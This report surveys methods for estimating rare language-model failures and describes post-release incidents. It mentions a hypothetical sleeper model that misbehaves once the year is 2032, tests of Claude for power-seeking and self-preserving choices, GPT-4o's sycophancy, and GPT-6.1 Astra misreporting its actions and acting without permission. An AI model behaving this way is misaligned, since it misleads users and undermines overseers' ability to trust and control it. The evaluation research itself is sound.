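Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from finding failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. All three require a definition of failure. The last two also require a model of how likely each situation is, which engineers build from expert knowledge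 or recorded data.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The leak could be a rare output on ordinary conversations or the usual output on a rare conversation. Running an ordinary conversation several million times would almost certainly reveal the first kind of leak, but it would never reveal the second, because only the rare conversation triggers it.

Research on estimating the probability of rare language model outputs began with rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small models that always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so each input either produced a given token or didn't. They studied tokens that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 model runs, so direct sampling would usually find nothing. Importance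 sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for having searched, worked best. They were interested in such inputs partly because a change in the input distribution can make them much more common.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare outputs by fixing one input and estimating how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to a harmful reply. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When it chose tokens randomly and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

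Some of that increase may come from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000, that alone would produce at least one flag on 63% of the questions. But the same grader flagged only 17.9% of the questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase.

### Forecasting the worst input

A team with a small test may want to know how bad the worst input will be among the far larger number it will receive in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this as follows:

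1. Draw m inputs at random and estimate the failure probability p of each, for example by running it many times.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the input ranked r, the share of test inputs that score at least as high is r/m.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one input in n should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

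The two logarithms are there because p can't go below 0 or above 1. As p rises from 0 to 1, −log p falls from infinity to 0, and ψ rises from minus infinity to infinity. We can therefore extend a line through the scores as far as necessary without predicting an impossible probability.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which the probability of a value above ψ is

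S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is nearly ε for small ε, S(ψ) is then nearly equal to that term, and

log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β.

This is a straight line. The individual scores need not follow a Gumbel distribution themselves, as long as their maximum does. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = μ + β log n, so

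−log p = e^(−μ) · n^(−β).

Each time the number of inputs grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a failure probability of 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 0.01. Then −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a factor of two thirds, and the forecast applies the same factor again at each step:

| Number of inputs | −log p | Score ψ | Failure probability of the worst input |
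|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

If the team assumed that p would keep rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in inputs, it would forecast certain failure at 100,000 inputs and an impossible probability of 10 at a million.

The same line also forecasts how common bad inputs are. In this example, about one input in 51,000 would fail more than 10% of the time. The line can also be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure when each input runs once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The worst 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs would together produce about five failures, so at least one failure is almost certain, even though no single input fails more than 13% of the time.

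The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 inputs had a failure probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.29. If that input's probability were 0.005, the forecast would be 0.04. Fitting ten scores instead of two makes the line more stable, but in a test of 1,000 inputs those ten cover only the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. A forecast for 100,000 inputs extends the line beyond that range by twice the range's length.

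Measuring the scores also takes many runs. An input with a failure probability of 0.001 will probably not fail in 500 runs, and running each of 1,000 inputs 1,000 times takes a million runs. Jones and colleagues suggest ending the runs early for inputs that are clearly not among the worst, since only the ten highest scores matter.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 inputs for each of 19 requests for dangerous technical information. For four Anthropic models, they used 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the worst result among a separate 10,000 to 90,000. The log-normal baseline, a simpler method, fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from it.

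| | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst input: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst input: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of inputs above a threshold: average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst input was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, and with 1,000 inputs the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten.

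In most of these tests, the researchers saved computing power by defining failure as one particular sentence, or a key word in it, whose probability they could calculate without running the model repeatedly. But a model can reveal the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they ran 10,000 inputs on Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times each and counted any reply that contained the key word. Forecasts for the worst input were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether its failure probability would exceed 50%.

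Another experiment is closer to the shop's situation because it varied the developer's instructions to the assistant. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then measured how likely Claude was, under each set, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a team most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

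Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a testing budget. To find the single worst input, a tester could have a cheap model write many inputs or an expensive model write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

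### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common during the test and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use, Q(x) the probability with which the test draws it, and h(x) 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in use is

Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from Q. A team can therefore draw k cases from Q and estimate the rate as

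(1/k) Σᵢ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

The weight of a case is the ratio P/Q. For the estimate to be right on average, Q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible in ordinary use.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 conversations and draws gift-card refunds 20% of the time instead of 0.2%. It can expect 190 failures among 200 gift-card refunds and 16 among the 800 other conversations. The weights are 0.2/20 = 0.01 for the refunds and 99.8/80 = 1.2475 for the rest. The estimated failure rate is (190 × 0.01 + 16 × 1.2475)/1,000 = 2.19%, which is the true rate.

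Importance sampling greatly improves the estimate of how often gift-card refunds go wrong across all traffic. The true rate is 0.19%, and the standard error falls from 0.14 percentage points with random sampling to 0.012. For the overall failure rate, the standard error rises slightly, from 0.46 points to 0.49, because most failures are in the other conversations, which the test now samples less. Importance sampling improves on random sampling only if the team samples more heavily where the failures it is counting occur.

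### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Nobody can list the possible rare failures and sample them more often, so Angell and colleagues sample replies from an altered, less safe version of the model. Both versions assign a probability to every token, so the researchers can calculate each reply's weight exactly.

If the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the altered version once in ten, each harmful reply from the altered version has a weight of about 0.001. In 500 runs, the altered version gives about 50 harmful replies, so the estimate of the original's failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. In 500 runs, the original would have a 95% chance of giving no harmful replies.

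The researchers make the altered version by taking the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and adding it to the model's activity as it writes. Adding more of this difference produces more harmful replies but makes them less like what the original model would write, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes less precise. The researchers therefore blend in some of the original model's probabilities and let the original model finish the reply after a set number of tokens. They choose these settings with the cross-entropy method, a standard way of tuning such a sampler.

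The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct runs while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs. But the comparison excluded questions that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 runs, where a team would most need the method. For one question, the method estimated a rate of five harmful replies in a trillion, which is too low for any direct test to check.

The estimates also changed greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million probability of failing on one question, but a 19% probability of failing on its most harmful rewording. An estimate for one input is therefore weak evidence about similar inputs, so a team needs to test many.

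Such estimates can be combined to forecast the worst new input. If a share s of the test inputs has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new inputs also has one above it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, which put versions of nearly every question in both parts.

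In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also use a less safe model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend this model with the original in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls in roughly a straight line as the original's share grows, so they extend the line to 100% to estimate the original's rate.

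The method was tested on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. It was as good as direct sampling at identifying the ones the model would accept at least once in 100,000 runs, and it needed up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate.

### Spending more runs on near-failures

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and concentrates the runs on cases that seem likely to fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many replies to one input, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, which share the group's total weight.

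Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial replies look suspicious and together have 1% of the total weight. The method copies them until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and cuts the ordinary replies to 500. If 50 of the suspicious copies end in failure and no other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%.

The estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups replies, but good groups make it more precise. A grader can tell little from the first few words of a reply, so Liu and colleagues group replies by the model's internal activity at first and by the grader's score later.

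The new method was tested on a small story-writing model that wrote a toxic story about once in 81,000 attempts. With the budget of 14,336 stories, direct sampling would find no toxic stories 84% of the time, while the best version of the new method found none only about 3% of the time. But its estimates varied a great deal between runs. By the paper's own measure, it was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the version that relied on the grader alone was less efficient.

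The average estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was within a few per cent of the reference rate. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million and could easily be wrong by 30%. The variation between runs is a fairer comparison, and in this test the method's estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with three harmful requests. Their estimates had errors of 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%. Direct sampling with the same budget would have been at least as precise for the two more common failures, but less than half as precise for the rarest.

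RareTrap uses the same idea to search for rare inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often random prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive replies:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and rank the replies by severity.
2. Keep the worst 100. The mildest of these sets a threshold that a random prompt exceeds 10% of the time.
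3. Make small changes to the 100 prompts, rejecting any that fall below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the severity that counts as failure.

The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, failure meant a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, with 10% kept at each, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. So the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs, and direct sampling would have found about one such reply in the same number of runs.

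In four cases, Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling and the results agreed. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer failures.

The prompts are random sequences of about 40 tokens, which RareTrap picks using the vocabulary of a second model. Using a different second model changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. For one Nemotron model, the estimated rate of overlong replies was 54.5% with one vocabulary and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as the failure rates to expect in actual use.

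The methods differ in what they measure and in how much access to the model they need:

| Method | What varies | What it estimates | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Inputs, with many replies to each | How often the worst of n new inputs fails | Replies |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one input | How often that input fails | The model's weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one input | How often that input fails | Partial replies, and internal activity for the best results |
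| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | What share of random prompts causes a severe reply | Replies |

A shop that rents its model from another company can use the methods that need only the model's replies. To use RareTrap, it would have to vary real conversations instead of random tokens, and it would need a severity score that rises gradually towards failure. The natural score, the amount missing from a refund, is zero in almost every conversation that isn't a refund on a split payment, so it wouldn't guide the search until the search had already found such a refund.

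### Failures that the sampling cannot reach

Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. They didn't test what happens when that distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new purposes for it. A forecast based on last spring's logs, like any other test on those logs, would miss failures involving part-payment by gift card.

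Even with the right distribution, the test has to be large enough to show what the extreme inputs are like. Suppose an assistant fails 95% of the time on one kind of request, which makes up 0.01% of traffic, and the failure probabilities in the earlier table describe everything else. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such request. Without one, the team would forecast that the worst of 100,000 conversations fails 13% of the time, when about ten of them fail 95% of the time. The straight line can describe inputs that get gradually worse, but it can't predict a separate group of inputs missing from the test.

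Importance sampling has the same weakness, and it can be harder to notice because the test produces more failures than ordinary sampling would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures, the few that do appear in the test will have enormous weights. The estimate then varies wildly or falls towards zero.

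A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that insults users with one word once in a million replies and with another once in 100,000. A less safe version of the model often uses the first word but almost never the second. Extrapolating from that version gives an estimate of one insult per million replies, when the true rate is 11 per million.

Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model into the altered one, so every possible reply has some chance of appearing. This makes the estimate correct on average over endless runs, but it doesn't help much in a test of 500 runs if a reply's chance of appearing is one in a million.

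Some failures depend on a trigger that no test input would contain. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argued that examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than running it on more inputs.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a version of this on models with one, two or four layers. Searches for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so the estimated probability was zero. They reduced the number of zero estimates by searching the model's possible internal states instead, in gradual steps like RareTrap's. But this method assumes how likely each internal state is, and the estimate will be wrong if the real states follow a different distribution.

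### Defining the failure in advance

All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already described. Before anyone had thought of calculator hacking, OpenAI could not have estimated how often it would happen. Estimating how many unknown kinds of failure remain is a separate problem.

Teams also change their definition of failure as they learn more, and some estimation methods remain more accurate than others when they do. Liu and colleagues first estimated the rate of very toxic stories, then lowered the threshold to include milder ones and reused the same samples. The methods that reweight samples underestimated the rate for the wider category by about 60%, because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensemble's samples all come from the original model, so they remain valid under a new definition. Its error was 1% to 2% when it used the model's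 internal activity, and 14% when it used only the grader's score.

### Whether it is worse to guess too high or too low

An underestimate can lead a team to release a dangerous application, while an overestimate can delay a useful one or waste testing effort. The choice of method depends partly on which mistake is worse. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p as

log(p̂/p) + p/p̂ − 1,

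which is zero for a perfect estimate. By this measure, an estimate ten times too low costs 4.8 times as much as one ten times too high. But the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and such estimates are common for very rare failures. Parulekar and Liu proposed a family of scores that stay finite at zero and let the team choose how much worse an underestimate is.

The best method in the paper's experiments depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were each penalized. When the two penalties were similar, the paper's own method was better than or about equal to the strongest alternative. When underestimates were penalized much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate.

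For leaked bank details, the shop would probably prefer a method that overestimates the risk. Jones and colleagues' method did so in about two thirds of its forecasts for the worst input but was too low in the rest, and the paper's forecasts have no error bars. A forecast of one in two million should therefore give little reassurance to a team that would block a release at one leak in a million conversations.

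## The case for gradual release, and what late discoveries show

If a team can't show before release that a failure is rare enough, it can still limit how many people the failure affects. It can release the new version to a small share of users, monitor it and withdraw it quickly if something goes wrong. Supporters of this approach argue that some failures appear only in real use, so a team should put its effort into small rollouts, monitoring and fast reversal instead of another round of tests.

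Google's *Canarying Releases* makes this argument for all software. Test environments never quite match the real one and tests don't cover every situation, so some defects will reach users. In Google's experience, most incidents start with a code release or a settings change.

### What testing cannot establish

Safety engineers had a similar debate long before language models. Around 1990, some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft needed a failure rate below one per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000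 copies at once would still take 114 years.

The two NASA researchers also considered whether a team could repair bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

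Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record is worth. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The formula also applies to conversations: if 5,000 test conversations contain no leak of bank details, the chance of a million more without a leak is 5,000/1,005,000, or about 0.5%. A team may have good reason to be more optimistic, for example because the assistant can't open other customers' records, but then its confidence comes mostly from that reason rather than from the test.

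Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most common faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time between failures grew by a factor of 3.7 while total testing time grew by a factor of 12. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time.

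These figures don't apply directly to a shop's assistant. An hour without failure is so hard to guarantee for flight software because it handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The shop's assistant receives inputs at a rate somewhere between these two, and three million test conversations would be expensive but possible.

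In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They argued that longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the outputs does so correctly. For example, three million conversations with no recorded failures would be little evidence of safety if the shop's grader couldn't recognise a leak.

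If testing can't provide enough confidence, one option is to start with a small release and expand it as safe operation justifies. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out the mathematics for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and it would take about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse. Bishop and colleagues ask how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Safe driving extends this "confidence horizon", and the fleet can grow as long as its driving stays within the horizon.

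For an observer with no prior information, a clean record justifies only a small next stage. If the shop accepted a 10% chance of a leak at each stage, 9,000 clean conversations would justify only 1,000 more. Bishop and colleagues also let assessors use prior knowledge, as long as they state it cautiously.

The evidence also applies only to the version that produced it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to extend this kind of method to vehicles whose software changes, but it assumes that the change is an improvement. Language model applications change often, and several recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic began with changes that their engineers expected to be improvements.

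### Shadow runs, staged rollouts and A/B tests

In a shadow run, which Google calls teeing, the team copies live traffic to the new version and discards its replies, so customers see only the old version's. Unlike a replay of old logs, a shadow run uses current inputs and can use the real servers, which matters because OpenAI's largest forecasting errors came from differences between its test software and the software that serves ChatGPT. But customers are still responding to the old version, and the two versions can interfere with each other. If the shadow assistant could use the real refund tool, for example, the shop would pay every refund twice.

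In a staged rollout, real users receive the new version's replies. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) defines it as a series of stages, each exposing a larger share of users to the new version than the last. Engineers often call a small early stage a canary release.

Monitoring has to report the old and new versions separately. In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. The overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

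An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups over the same period. Comparing this week with last week is less reliable, because a holiday or another release could explain the difference. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft runs an A/B test at every stage of a rollout. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

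n = 16σ²/δ²,

where σ² is the variance of whatever the team measures and δ is the smallest difference it wants to detect. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many users, and small early stages can reveal only large changes:

| Stage at Microsoft | Users | Duration | Detectable change, relative to the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Up to several hundred | Up to a week | About 10% |
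| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
| All users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or more | About 0.5% |

People in the early stages also aren't typical of all users. Xia and colleagues warn that a problem will probably go unnoticed if it affects people who are poorly represented at that stage. For example, if the shop's own staff rarely pay by gift card, a staff trial probably won't reveal the refund defect.

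Feedback from volunteers can also mislead. When Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android, most users who gave feedback said they liked it. The A/B test showed that engagement rose among people who edited documents, about 30% of users, but fell among those who only read them, and Microsoft redesigned the feature.

There is less evidence on how many failures gradual release prevents. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, which would leave three quarters to other methods. The estimate is for Waze's own conventional software and appears in a post promoting a tool for canary releases.

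### One week at 1% of traffic

Suppose a new version of the assistant introduces the gift-card defect, and the shop sends that version 1% of its traffic for a week. The trial will include about 2,300 conversations. Between four and five of them will be gift-card refunds, and about 4.4 will fail.

So the failure almost certainly occurs during the trial, but somebody has to notice it. If 5% of affected customers complain, the chance of at least one complaint is about 20%. The shop would probably hear no complaints that week and release the version to everyone, after which the defect would cause about 1,900 failures a month.

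An A/B test of the overall failure rate wouldn't help at this size. The defect raises the rate from 2.00% to 2.19%, and by the formula, detecting that requires more than 90,000 conversations in each group. At 1% of traffic, this would take about nine months. Splitting all traffic evenly between the versions would take about six days, but the defect would affect nearly 190 customers in that time. And if the old version had the same defect, the defect wouldn't cause a difference between the groups, however long the test ran.

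The team would learn much more from the same week by looking at the conversations. Splitting the results by payment method would show that nearly all of the four or five gift-card refunds failed, compared with 2% of such refunds in the control group. If nobody thought to split them that way, the team could run a grader on all 2,300 conversations. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies would flag about 90 conversations, including about four of the gift-card refunds. One person could read those 90 in a day or two.

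### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also like a failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

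The offline evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

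The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The offline tests had missed the failure. It did appear in the A/B test, but it counted as a success because the test measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. A larger A/B test would only have made that result look more certain. The measurements were misleading and a few people's impressions were right, whereas in the Word trial the measurements had corrected a false impression from users' comments.

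OpenAI's account largely supports the criticism that it tested only for problems on its list. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and tests for problems such as hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. But staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. The hands-on testing, which wasn't limited to a list, also produced a warning, but OpenAI overruled it.

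Wider exploration would probably have caught the problem, because the behaviour was common enough for users to notice within days. A reader asked to describe the differences between a few hundred old and new replies, rather than pick the nicer ones, should have seen it. An adaptive search would have needed a grader that counted flattery as a failure. If the grader had measured quality by user approval, even a very thorough search would have missed the problem.

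### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's replies had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to bugs in the systems that run the model. One bug at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were likely to go to the same server.

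Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English reply. A third, in a compiler, sometimes made the model drop the most likely token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases all missed these bugs. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The misrouting would also have been hard to see in an average. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would have risen by less than one percentage point even if all of those requests had failed.

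Searching for difficult inputs would have helped little, because the misrouting depended on which server a request reached, not on what the user asked. To find it, Anthropic would have had to run evaluations on its live servers and split the results by server type. It has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Of these cases, this one most clearly supports putting effort into monitoring instead of more testing before release.

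Even after the complaints began, the cause was hard to find. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported, so the engineers couldn't simply look through the failures. An attempted repair had also made things worse. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related bug. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and the removal exposed the compiler bug.

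### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, increased again in March and April 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that two months of complaints had real causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found three separate causes in the software and instructions around the model, which had not itself become worse.

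One was an instruction telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in its final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and the evaluations it chose showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

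The original tests did not cover this failure. A wider set caught it afterwards and would have caught it beforehand. But a drop of 3% is easy to overlook. If it is a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it would take nearly 4,000 tasks per version by the formula for A/B tests, though running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. In a large set of evaluations, one may also show such a drop by chance. Both models got worse, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic gives no error bars.

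Another change was supposed to make it cheaper to resume a session after a long break. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

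Those tests didn't cover sessions that resume after an hour, which is when the bug appears. A replay could easily miss it too, because replaying the messages one after another removes the pause that triggers the bug. Tests with pauses of different lengths would have found it, if somebody had thought to write them. A better code review might also have caught it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the change to review along with the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

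The remaining change was to make the model think less by default. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic considered this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting. More testing of outputs would not have changed much, since the company already knew about the loss of quality. A small trial could have shown which option users preferred.

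Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find these problems. But a commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with the tool, while in an automated pipeline it goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". A team whose application runs unattended therefore can't rely on complaints. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, plus longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

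### Later cases from 2026

An A/B test against the previous version can miss a problem that grows slowly from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. A single mention was harmless, and no evaluation score fell. The habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models.

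The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had accidentally rewarded such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 27 times its share of responses. Splitting the replies by personality would have revealed the source, as splitting refunds by payment method does for the shop, but someone would first have had to count the goblin mentions. Comparing each new model with a much older one, as well as with its predecessor, would make slow changes like this easier to see.

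In September 2026, OpenAI found safety problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before launch and cancelled its release, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. The decision kept a promise OpenAI had made after the GPT-4o episode to let problems such as deception block a launch.

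Companies mostly publish accounts of failures that users have already noticed, and failures caught before release seldom become news. These cases are therefore useful as examples of how testing can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### What late discovery costs

Software engineers often quote a fixed multiplier for how much more it costs to repair a bug after release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts don't support any such figure, because they give no costs in money. They do show how long each problem affected users:

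| Problem | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September 2025 | 30–42 |
| Nonsensical tokens in Claude's replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Less thinking by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
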